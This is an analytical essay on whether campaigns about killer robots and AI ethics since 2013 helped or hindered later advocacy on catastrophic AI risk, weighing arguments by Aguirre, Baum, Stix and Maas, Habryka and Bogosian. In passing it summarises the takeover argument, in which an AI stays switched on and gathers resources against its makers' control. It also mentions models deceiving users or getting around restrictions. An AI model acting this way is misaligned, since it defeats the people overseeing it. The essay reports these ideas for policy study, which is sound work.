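# Did Campaigns on Near-Term AI Harms Help or Hinder Later Work on Catastrophic Risk?

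## Killer-robot, AI ethics and existential-risk campaigns since 2013

Since 2013, three loosely connected groups have pressed governments and companies to limit what they do with artificial intelligence. Disarmament organisations want a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. Researchers and activists in AI ethics study and contest harm from systems already in use, such as hiring or policing algorithms that treat one group of people worse than another. Advocates concerned with existential risk, meaning outcomes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, worry mainly about future systems that nobody could control. Governments listened to the campaigns on weapons and fairness first. People disagree about whether that made it easier or harder to get action on catastrophic risk later.

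### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Gubrud (2014), in *Stopping killer robots*, defined autonomous weapons as robots that, once switched on, select and attack targets on their own. A few academics had been warning about them for years. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with three colleagues in 2009. He later told fellow campaigners that the effort had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, 2013). Disarmament organisations changed that. Article 36, a small British group, called for a ban in March 2012 and says in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* that it was the first non-governmental organisation to do so. Seven such organisations formed a coalition in New York that October and launched it in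 London on 23 April 2013.

In *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. The coalition argued that a robot could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for a wrongful killing. It also feared that these weapons would set off an arms race and make governments readier to start wars, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. The coalition did not argue that machines would escape human control and turn on their makers. Sharkey said at the launch that killer robots were "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots", though he also warned the founding conference that swarms of military programs might interact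 unpredictably and start a conflict by accident.

The leaders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots knew more about treaties than about AI. Jody Williams had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. Steve Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch, had worked on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which he cited at the founding conference as proof that states can ban a weapon before it harms anyone. Mary Wareham, also of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the coalition until March 2021. Most of the money at that time came from an anonymous group of private donors in Geneva, through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. The coalition's *Annual Report 2020* (2022) lists total revenue of about $1.16 million for the year to March 2021. The foundation now runs a fund that supports both the coalition and the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, according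 to its *Presenting the Peace Fund* (2025).

By the end of 2025 the Stop Killer Robots coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries. Its *Annual Report 2025* explains that the coalition had also widened its remit to cover AI that helps soldiers pick targets and the collection of personal data that can feed such systems. This brings it much closer to the concerns of AI ethics than it was in 2013.

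### Fairness, accountability and transparency

AI ethics has no founding date as clear as the London launch, but the closest thing to one is a workshop that Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised in Montreal on 12 December 2014, at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Their abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, drew on a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year, which warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to. The organisers asked what formal property would make a classifier fair, whether it could stay accurate once its designers had removed the bias, and how an outsider might test an existing system for compliance with a policy. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who attended, recalled in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014),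 that when she left her job in 2011 to work on these problems, she knew of nobody else who was thinking about them. The workshop three years later brought together lawyers, computer scientists and policy people.

The workshops grew into a conference in 2018, which its organisers later renamed FAccT. The first one met at New York University's law school, and many of its committee chairs were law professors, according to *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, a participant's account. A sister conference on AI, ethics and society began the same year. AI ethics was more a research field with activists in it than a campaign, and it never had a single demand or headquarters. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists the field's typical remedies as participatory design, institutional governance and strong regulatory oversight. Its donors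 included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who gave $10 million to start a fund for AI ethics and governance at MIT and Harvard, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors pour $583 million into artificial intelligence programs and research*.

Governments paid attention to AI ethics early. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, call the field's success in getting policy attention unusual for so young a subject, and observe that official AI strategies very commonly devote large sections to ethics. They also list autonomous weapons, along with job losses and algorithmic bias, among the worries that drove the field up to 2020, so the disarmament campaign and AI ethics were never sharply separate.

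### Existential-risk advocacy

Organised worry about extinction from AI is older than either of the other movements. Campos and Schiff trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at every cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had concluded that such a system might kill everyone, and changed course. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the argument to many more readers with *Superintelligence* in 2014. The argument is that people can probably build a machine that far exceeds them in the abilities that matter for taking power. Its goals need not resemble theirs, since high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and staying switched on and acquiring resources will usually serve whatever goal it has. So unless somebody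 works out beforehand how to give such a machine the right goals, people may be unable to stop it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched at MIT in May 2014 and brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico the following January (FLI, *Our history*). The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists five founders, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Days after the Puerto Rico meeting, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a grant programme, most of it for technical research, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). Six months later, FLI passed £1 million from Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy to the Oxford and Cambridge centres (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

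In 2015, then, these people mostly wanted research. Campos and Schiff date the large turn towards policy to the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. FLI's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems appeared in the same period. Open Philanthropy's programme in this area began in 2016 and had made $330 million in grants by 2023, an average of around $40 million a year. That is more than thirty times the weapons coalition's income in 2020–21, though the two figures are not directly comparable because much of the grant money paid for laboratories and training rather than campaigning. Still, a movement with that much funding might have made considerable progress without outside help.

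FLI also worked on disarmament. It published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, and in 2018 over 200 companies and organisations and 2,600 individuals signed its pledge not to take part in developing them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) lists the pledge among the year's events. Anyone who credits the killer-robot campaign with helping existential-risk work has to decide whether to count FLI's weapons work as part of that campaign or as part of existential-risk work.

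### Why people dispute the labels

Writers often call the concerns of the weapons and ethics groups "near-term" and those of the existential-risk group "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels mix up four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, algorithms already in use could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations.

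Autonomous weapons fit badly into the division between near-term and long-term AI issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone found them among the standard examples of a near-term issue, yet at the campaign's founding conference in 2013 Goose estimated that their acquisition was five to thirty years away, and Article 36's *Media Advisory* (2013) said only that armies could deploy them within twenty years. The campaign was asking governments to act on a danger that had not yet arrived, as existential-risk advocates also do.

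Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping the word "long-term" altogether because forecasts had shortened. A leading forecast from 2020 had put its median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many experts were talking about single-digit years. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argued that "near-term" can belittle people by implying that they are short-sighted. They also objected to dividing the field into "ethics" and "safety", because concern for future generations is an ethical position, and a person whom the police wrongly arrest on an algorithm's advice has good reason to call that a matter of safety.

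AI ethics and AI safety researchers are divided, though those labels may be poor. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% did little of either. Terms about injustice, facial recognition and a person's means of appeal appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while terms about catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoor" attacks appeared almost only in the safety papers. Both studies count academic authors, so they leave out most disarmament campaigners.

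Here, near-term or present harms are those that AI already causes or could soon cause, including harms from autonomous weapons. The terms do not imply that these harms will be short-lived. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to death or disruption on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are names for the two communities and do not imply that either cares more about ethics or safety than the other.

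### What "helped" means

The earlier campaigns helped if work on catastrophic risk made more progress than it would have without them, and hindered if it made less. Progress can mean more money, better research, stronger laws or wider agreement between states, and the answer may differ for each. The comparison is with a world in which the technology advanced exactly as it did, including ChatGPT, but nobody campaigned about killer robots or biased algorithms. Nobody can observe that world, so any answer depends on an estimate of what would have happened in it.

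Campos and Schiff explain counterfactual impact with a research grant. If Alice wins one, its impact is the difference between what she discovers and what would have been discovered without it, which may be slight if ten other teams are working on her problem. They also use Open Philanthropy's $30 million gift to OpenAI to show how hard this difference is to estimate. Critics say the gift sped up a dangerous technology, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. They disagree even though the amount and recipient are known, and the influence of one social movement on another is much harder to estimate.

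The order of events reveals very little about whether earlier campaigns helped or hindered later work. Suppose a government adopts ethics rules for its own algorithms in 2019 and safety rules for the most powerful AI models in 2024. Officials may have learned from the first set how to write the second. But ChatGPT came out in between, and if the alarm it caused would have produced the 2024 rules anyway, the 2019 rules contributed nothing. The 2019 rules may even have delayed the later ones, if ministers believed that they had already dealt with AI. Because the dates fit all three explanations, choosing between them would require other evidence, such as a similar government that never had the 2019 rules, or records of officials reusing the earlier text.

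Influence could travel by at least five channels:

- A treaty, law or forum for one issue may give later negotiators something to copy (a precedent effect), while a failed one may convince them that agreement is hopeless.
- Attention to present harms may teach the public to take AI's dangers seriously in general, or it may use up the time and money that journalists, ministers and donors have for the subject, which is crowding out.
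- Trust grows when campaigners work together and drains away when they accuse one another of chasing the wrong problem.
- People and institutions can move across, as when a regulator who hired staff to audit algorithms for bias later asks them to test advanced models.
- Party politics may carry over too, so that a politician who comes to see AI regulation as the other party's cause votes against all of it.

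Each channel also runs in two directions. Campaigns on present harms may affect work on catastrophic risk, which is the question here, and advocacy about catastrophic risk may affect work on present harms. Most of the public quarrel is about the second effect. Häggström expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that the complaints came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Researchers have followed the quarrel, so most studies also measure how talk of extinction affects concern about bias or surveillance. How much we can infer from them about the opposite direction depends on the channel. If the public had a fixed amount of attention for AI, either cause would gain at the other's expense, and we could learn something about both directions by testing one. Trust is not symmetrical in this way, since ethics researchers may resent the safety community's money and fame without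 safety researchers resenting anything in return.

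## The view that early campaigns helped

The fullest case that work on killer robots helps with catastrophic risk comes from inside the existential-risk movement. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, had the impression that many effective altruists thought autonomous weapons unimportant. In a November 2020 post meant to change their minds, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he called governing these weapons "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Rival governments and large companies may one day have to agree on limits to AGI, and Aguirre did not believe they could learn how to do so without earlier experience.

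### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

One of the seven parallels Aguirre lists between autonomous weapons and AGI is racing. A government or company determined not to come second will neglect safety to get there faster, and with weapons the arms race is literal. Aguirre thinks such races are easy to lose and very hard to win, because a country loses if it falls behind and also if the competition leaves everyone in more danger. In his example, a country that destroyed every enemy missile in a first strike could still starve in the nuclear winter afterwards. A commenter on the post pointed out that seeing this does not end a race. Both sides may know they would be better off if everyone held back, and still build because neither can count on the other. A weapons treaty would therefore be useful for AGI if it established a way for rivals to rely on each other's restraint.

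Two more parallels concern the participants. Armed forces and national governments inevitably take part in decisions about weapons. Governments will probably take part in decisions about AGI too, and armed forces may. This is probably the best point in the post, because it explains why ordinary AI regulation cannot provide the same practice. Standards bodies, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) tend to leave military AI out of their discussions deliberately, because this makes agreement easier. Their officials therefore learn little about bargaining over national power, which would be central to the most dangerous kind of AGI race.

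Aguirre mentions secrecy only briefly. Governments hide what their weapons can do, and in both fields some technical knowledge is dangerous to publish. One reader worried that a country could secretly break a ban on autonomous weapons more easily than one on chemical or nuclear arms. An inspector can look for an enrichment plant, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Anyone checking an agreement on AGI would have a similar problem and could learn from inspectors who had solved it for drones.

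Responsibility is easier to think about with weapons than with AGI. Aguirre shares the disarmament campaign's worry about who would answer for a wrongful killing, and also asks the harder question of whether a weapon should be able to refuse a commander's illegal order. That ability would let the weapon disobey, which is what people fear from advanced AI, but leaving it out would remove an old safeguard, since human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders. Designers of any powerful AI will have to decide when it may overrule the person in charge, and armies may have to decide this first.

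Loss of control is the parallel closest to the worries of existential-risk advocates. Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to become less predictable as their AI improves, once they are fighting each other. An army wants to know what its own machines will do, but an enemy who also knows can exploit it, so the army has a reason to let the machines improvise. It also wants them to react faster than the enemy's. If both armies follow these incentives, their swarms could escalate a fight that nobody predicted, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

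Aguirre's remaining parallel is that the source of danger shifts from incompetence to competence as systems improve. A crude weapon may fail to tell a farmer from a fighter, while a good one cheaply kills whomever its owner chooses. Aguirre imagines a tiny armed drone that costs $100 to make. If half the drones fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and $40 million buys 100,000 deaths from drones that might fit in one shipping container. A regulator who looked only for malfunctions would miss this danger, as well as the danger from an AGI that competently pursued the wrong goal.

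Those figures support a separate claim, that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction. If so, limiting them reduces catastrophic risk whether or not anyone copies the treaty later. Aguirre also thinks these weapons make war between major powers more likely. He takes estimates that put the chance of a nuclear war between them at 0.5% to 20% over the next few decades, assumes 1 to 7 billion deaths, and calculates that raising the chance by a tenth would cause between 500,000 and 150 million more deaths on average. The range is very wide because the inputs are little better than guesses, and the tenth is only an illustration. This direct benefit also depends on governments limiting the weapons, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports limited progress after more than a decade of UN talks. The experience of negotiating could still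 be useful without a treaty.

Although armies are hard to bargain with, Aguirre argues that lethal autonomous weapons offer "the easiest possible opportunity" for a win among military powers. When leading AI researchers voted on the Asilomar Principles, FLI's guidelines for the field, the principle against an arms race in these weapons received the most support. In one public survey, 61% of people opposed the weapons and 22% supported them, and in a later European survey, 73% wanted a treaty. Aguirre acknowledges that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both surveys and that other research found such opinions easy to shift. He also thought that few arms manufacturers were yet earning money from anything a treaty would prohibit. Autonomous weapons are a sensible place to begin if they remain unpopular and have no lobby behind them, but critics expect armies to want them more as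 they improve.

Aguirre proposed that governments start by banning small, cheap drones that hunt people, leave automated missile defences alone, and negotiate over the weapons in between. Weapons that stayed legal would be subject to rules on tracking, exports and human control. He hoped that the experience of agreeing with rivals on which decisions people may hand to machines would carry over to AGI. A sceptic asked whether the landmine treaty had taught anybody much that would help with AGI. Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and that people had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology, but he did not say what they had learned.

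Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, had made a related argument five years earlier in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In *Stopping Killer Robots and Other Future Threats* (2015), Baum conceded that autonomous weapons could take some burdens off soldiers, and listed dangers such as tyrants turning the machines on their own people when human soldiers refused to obey. But to him the campaign mattered most because it was trying to stop a weapon in advance. He called it "a test-case, a warm-up" for threats from biotechnology, geoengineering and AI that might leave nobody able to respond afterwards.

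Governments have had little practice of that kind. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) counts six kinds of weapon that governments have banned, and credits civil society with driving the three latest bans, on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Only the laser ban, which Goose had cited in 2013, came before the weapon had caused harm. If the great powers refused to sign a treaty, Baum's version of the argument could still hold, because its lesson is about acting early. Aguirre's would be hard to sustain, because he wants governments to practise reaching agreement between rival military powers.

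### What AI ethics could pass on

The case for AI ethics rests more on people and habits than on treaties. Baum also made this case, briefly in *Tackling near and far AI threats at once* (2016) and at length in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He thought the quarrel over present and future AI distracted from a more important difference, between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it to benefit society. Anything that persuades more researchers to care about social effects should help both causes.

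Baum advised starting with present harms because AI researchers find them easier to take seriously. He expected this to help later because norms can last a long time, so people used to asking about social effects would also ask about those of advanced AI as it got closer. He also expected some people who began to think about ethics to come to care about future generations, as many existential-risk advocates had. Both ideas are plausible, but Baum names nobody who moved from algorithmic bias to catastrophic risk. His examples of durable norms include those against slavery and racism, which are backed by laws. A norm among computer scientists may be weaker, and Baum worried that high salaries in industry kept AI experts out of government.

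Some technical research serves both causes without anyone having to change their mind. Baum gives the example of research on unwanted side effects. An army may want to stop a drone that targets terrorists from killing civilians, and much later, somebody may need to stop a superintelligent stock-trading AI from attacking people who get in its way. In both cases a machine does harm while pursuing some other goal, and researchers do not know how to prevent this reliably. Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote a 2016 paper on problems of this sort. Baum reports that Amodei considered the problems the same for current and future AI, and that people in both camps had praised the paper.

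Baum comes closer to Aguirre on policy. Lawyers who write about driverless cars or military robots have to learn how AI works, and governments that regulate them need to hire people who understand the technology. That knowledge should still be there when more powerful systems arrive, as should any new institutions and any laws worded broadly enough to still apply. Much of this still had to be built in 2016, because computer scientists had less of a tradition of working with government than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers did.

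Other writers who wanted to bring the two communities together made a weaker claim. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two sets of issues are connected, and that researchers working on either had good reasons to take an interest in the other. That claim is about how the subjects relate, and it could be true even if campaigners on bias had never helped campaigners on extinction.

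Prunkl and Whittlestone mainly asked researchers to say which sense of "long-term" they meant, to state the beliefs behind their priorities, and to find out why others disagreed. One of their examples is an article in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom's argument about superintelligence by citing a survey of experts who did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence coming soon. Clearer writing might prevent such disputes and so make it easier for the two sides to work together. This would help both sides equally, whereas Baum describes specific ways in which attention to present harms could lead to work on catastrophic risk.

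### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggested how the two communities could campaign together without settling their differences. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It is suited to cases where the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute will not end soon. Stix and Maas credit such agreement with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

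Stix and Maas thought disunity would be damaging, because politicians who hear experts quarrelling may come to treat them all as interest groups, and the chance to shape a young field of policy does not last long. They also expected rules for current AI to be useful second-best tools when new problems appeared, a modest form of the precedent effect.

Their evidence comes from older technologies. Nanotechnologists argued publicly in 2003 and may have lost influence over policy as a result. Geneticists met in California in 1975 to set common standards for work on recombinant DNA, and their openness helped start a serious public discussion. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to an agreed position and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three chosen cases cannot prove much, and the missile case fits poorly because those scientists shared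 a theory of nuclear deterrence as well as a policy. Their success is better evidence for a united front than for alliances between people who support the same policy for different reasons.

Stix and Maas sketch four areas where they think AI researchers could cooperate despite different priorities: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. People concerned with present harms and people concerned with the distant future both have grounds to support the same restrictions on surveillance, for example. The first group wants to protect privacy and stop firms from manipulating their customers, while the second fears that a government could use the same tools to lock in its own values permanently. Stix and Maas also observe that FLI and other organisations with different motives had already been working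 together on military AI for years.

Mandatory incident reporting shows how such an agreement could work, though it is not among their examples. Suppose a bill would require AI companies to report serious failures to a regulator. An AI ethics group supports it because someone wrongly denied a benefit by an algorithm could then discover that it had failed hundreds of others in the same way, and use that evidence in court. An AI safety group supports it because reports of models deceiving users or getting around restrictions would give warning of more serious failures. Neither group has to convince the other that its own worry is the serious one. If the bill passes mainly because the ethics group can show legislators real victims, the safety group gains information it might not have obtained alone.

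The two groups would first disagree about what counts as an incident. The ethics group is likely to mean harm that a product has done to somebody, while the safety group also wants to hear about near misses inside a laboratory. Victims need the reports to be public, but publishing some reports about dangerous capabilities could show readers how to repeat the failure. A bill that covered only products on sale would give the ethics group most of what it wanted and the safety group very little.

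Stix and Maas expected difficulties of this kind. Because the partners have never examined their disagreement, they may not foresee which new question will end their alliance. They may also settle on a policy too early, when further argument would have led both to a better one. Worst of all, they may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible, which hides the dispute and requires nothing of anyone. Stix and Maas therefore advise tying every agreement to a concrete measure. In the reporting bill, that would mean listing the events that companies must report, including laboratory near misses, before either group promises its support.

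### What would have to be true

All of these authors wrote before ChatGPT, and they made forecasts rather than measuring an effect. Enough has happened since for others to check those forecasts. The relevant evidence must show how campaigns on present harms affected later work on catastrophic risk, not the reverse.

If Aguirre was right, the weapons talks should have produced something that negotiators on advanced AI can use, such as agreed wording, a method of inspection, or diplomats who move from one set of talks to the other. The major military powers should have taken a real part, since agreement among countries that were never going to build the weapons gives no practice in winning agreement from countries that might. There should also be some sign that the later negotiators borrowed from the earlier ones.

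Baum's argument implies that people who already cared about present harms were more receptive to concerns about catastrophic risk. If so, people in an experiment who have just read about biased algorithms or killer robots should worry about catastrophe more than people who have not, or at least no less. Much of the AI that seemed distant in 2018 has since arrived, so a noticeable number of the researchers who took up AI ethics in the 2010s should by now be turning to the risks of advanced systems. Government officials hired to deal with bias and privacy should also be doing some of the work on those systems.

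If Stix and Maas are right, joint campaigns should win laws that neither community could have won alone, and the partners should still be willing to work together on the next bill. Legislators and organisations that backed limits on facial recognition, for example, should support measures against catastrophic risk more often than otherwise similar ones that did not. The comparison has to be between similar ones because a legislator who likes regulating technology companies will vote for both measures, even if the earlier campaign had no effect on the later vote.

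## The view that early campaigns hindered

Aguirre also posted his essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about extinction from AI, and several readers there thought that a campaign against autonomous weapons might make AGI harder to govern. Neither they nor Aguirre offered measurements. But their objections do concern how campaigns on nearer harms affect later work on catastrophic risk, and they are specific enough to check.

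### A limited supply of goodwill

One reader expected a weapons treaty to change little about how armies use machine learning or how anyone develops AGI, and worried that it would use up countries' and companies' goodwill towards global rules on AI. This reader saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from people doing science and engineering or selling profitable services, and treaties about warfare did not seem like the right tool for that case.

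The treaty might also do little about weapons. Many campaigners want a rule that keeps a human "in the loop" by requiring a person to approve each attack. The same reader pointed out that somebody in an office could satisfy this rule by pressing "confirm" every time, without understanding which factors the software had used. To this reader, a ban on autonomous weapons seemed more like a law against fake news in social media feeds, where most people share the aim but nobody can say exactly what to prohibit. It seemed less like a ban on selling poison, which a country with no drug laws can sensibly pass before working out the rules for medicines. On this view, campaigners should have written a workable proposal before campaigning.

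Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill towards international agreements was finite. His intuition was that each agreement gives the next one a precedent and some machinery to use. He would choose a sensible treaty on powerful AI over one on weapons, but he doubted that anyone would have to make that choice. He admitted that he could be wrong, since a party in a legislature does have limited political capital. He also agreed that the weapons talks would matter less if private companies built AGI without much military involvement. Private companies have led the field since then, which supports the reader on this point.

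The reader then explained that the goodwill was between regulators and the people they regulate. On this view, the American drug regulator and the boards that approve research on human subjects do so much damage that people in those fields treat them as opponents. If governments imposed a costly and pointless rule about military software, AI companies would fight the next rule too, because they would expect worse to follow. This version is better than the original because it is clear whose goodwill would run out and why. However, it depends on companies having been burdened by a bad treaty on autonomous weapons, and governments still have no such treaty.

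Failed talks could also use up goodwill by tiring out diplomats. If that had happened, governments that spent years on the weapons talks should be more reluctant to discuss advanced AI than similar governments that stayed away, and some of their officials should cite the earlier talks as a reason. Companies that oppose rules on advanced AI should likewise cite their experience with military rules. Aguirre's view instead implies that governments that supported limits on weapons should join later AI agreements more readily.

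### Credibility that carries over

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worried more about whom governments would believe. FLI campaigns on both weapons and extinction, so an official who thinks it showed poor judgement about drones has a reason to discount what it says about alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Habryka thought that people earn the trust to design laws partly by not asking for bad or unnecessary ones. He therefore doubted the idea of using weapons as a test case, because a badly chosen test would leave FLI with less influence over AGI than no test at all.

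Habryka did not think FLI had chosen carefully. In its material, FLI assumed that some good law existed and wrote little about where that law should stop or when it would do harm. It also relied on viral campaigns with dramatic videos. The best known is *Slaughterbots* (2017), a fictional film in which terrorists attack a university with tiny drones that explode against people's heads. Habryka found FLI's writing almost indistinguishable from that of the environmental movement, which he blames for a lot of harmful regulation. He was open to rules on autonomous weapons, but he had not seen a proposal that looked both feasible and useful.

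Aguirre replied that there is no neutral default, because the American armed forces will have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not FLI takes part. He added that some of the better policies, such as renouncing autonomous weapons of mass destruction, make much less sense for one country without an international agreement. He gave the example of social media, which seems to have no policy but owes its present form to an American copyright act. Habryka accepted this in the abstract, but he still thought it easy enough to tell a world with more regulation from one with less, and he expected FLI's work to lead to more regulation.

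Aguirre also objected to judging a weapons treaty by the record of domestic business regulation. He believed that the treaties on biological weapons and outer space had made the world more stable while leaving the biotechnology and space industries healthy. Habryka answered that treaties and laws fail in similar ways, because both have to be simple enough to work between parties who do not trust each other. He had once talked to legal experts about the 1967 space treaty and came away thinking it was a mess that made it nearly impossible to own an asteroid or part of the Moon. Another participant blamed later governments for not updating the treaty. Habryka thought that anyone who campaigns for a law should expect governments not to update it, and should take responsibility for the result.

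A related charge is that campaigning against autonomous weapons antagonises the American government and armed forces, and so reduces the campaigners' influence on other matters. In his post, Aguirre calls this argument "terribly misguided". He argues that limits on these weapons would make the United States safer, and that officials may fail to see this because the experts who understand AI best have not talked to them enough. He adds that the government and the armed forces contain many people with different interests, so annoying some of them need not alienate them all.

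Much of Habryka's case depends on his low opinion of regulation. An official who favours arms control might trust FLI more after watching *Slaughterbots*. The point about shared reputation does not depend on anyone's politics, but it applies only to organisations that work on both issues. Human Rights Watch, for example, could not lose credibility on alignment because it had never claimed any. Confirming the argument would require finding officials who, because they had dealt with FLI over weapons, gave less weight to its 2023 letter calling for a pause than colleagues who had not.

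### The wrong target

Both of those objections would fail if the weapons campaign were well judged. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued that it was not. He wrote *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) for the EA Forum after Elon Musk and over a hundred experts asked the UN for a ban, and disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army. His service led him to think that philosophers had an unrealistic picture of killing in war. An artillery strike passes from an observer to a fire direction centre to a gun crew, and each follows a procedure without deliberating about whether the killing is moral. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander who had the wrong procedures in place, and Bogosian thought it could fall on an engineer in the same way.

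He also argued that the weapons might save lives. *On AI weapons* (2019), a longer essay that he posted under the name kbog, sets out the calculation most clearly. If half the people who die in wars are civilians and robots replace every soldier, each war kills half as many people, so wars would have to become more than twice as common before total deaths rose. If three quarters of the dead are civilians, wars would have to become only a third more common, but Bogosian considered even that unlikely. In the recent wars he looked at, civilians made up anywhere from 0.3% of the dead in the Falklands to more than 70% in Kosovo.

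Bogosian's calculation assumes that robots would kill civilians at about the same rate as soldiers do, and it leaves out the size of the wars. Aguirre expects the weapons to make nuclear war more likely, and he weighs that added risk against the soldiers' lives saved. If robots saved 50,000 soldiers in a war, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the expected deaths would outweigh the lives saved once the robots raised the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, so neither calculation can show whether the weapons are safe or dangerous. The disagreement depends on whether autonomous weapons make escalation more likely.

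A commenter on Bogosian's first post thought they do, and cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms made the American stock market fall by around 10% in minutes before it recovered. A military version might be a war between the United States and China that started by mistake and stopped just as quickly, with 100 million people dead. Bogosian replied that soldiers make mistakes too, and that a disaster that large would require automated decisions at the level of a whole theatre of war, which he did not expect soon. Militaries automate slowly, and by his count the crew of a destroyer had shrunk only from 350 to 250 in the seventy years since the Second World War.

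Another commenter asked what would happen if a president lost an election but still had the codes to a robot army. Human soldiers would probably refuse to keep him in office. Bogosian replied in 2017 that machines able to do everything soldiers do would need general intelligence, so people could demand that they also have "a decent moral compass". By 2019 he had come to think that control of autonomous weapons in a domestic power struggle was a more important and more neglected problem than accidents. So even a sceptic saw a danger in these weapons that could be catastrophic. He still concluded that they were more likely to do good than harm, although he thought that someone could reasonably be neutral.

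If Bogosian is right about the weapons, the campaign wasted effort, but that alone does not mean it hindered work on AGI. For that, he argued separately that few machines will have to meet stricter standards of safety and reliability than those built to kill people, so armies would be a good place to test AI and develop standards that others could adopt. A ban would lose this opportunity. It would also prepare people for the wrong policy, because he thought the aim should be to develop AGI safely rather than ban it.

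Aguirre replied that engineers would still have the opportunity to practise on defensive and non-lethal weapons under a treaty, because hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon. Bogosian also objected to stirring up hostility to the weapons in Western culture, and wanted opponents to work directly for an international treaty. He thought a stigma in English-speaking countries would amount to giving up the weapons unilaterally. Aguirre found this argument strange, since a country that wants others to give something up has to be willing in principle to give it up too.

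Another early commenter noticed a weakness in Bogosian's testing argument, which is that governments find it harder to share what they know about AI the more it matters to their armies. A company building AGI can't use a safety test that stays secret. The argument would gain support if AI companies had adopted methods that armies first developed for autonomous weapons, and if countries that restricted those weapons had produced fewer such methods.

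Critics of the film *Slaughterbots* had a different complaint, that it distracted people from what they saw as the real risk, AI that keeps improving itself. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin examines this complaint by turning the usual objections to the film into conditions that would have to hold before drones could threaten everyone. He cites Bogosian's 2017 post as an example of the complaint, but the post mostly argues that the weapons are not very harmful and that restricting them would do little about AGI.

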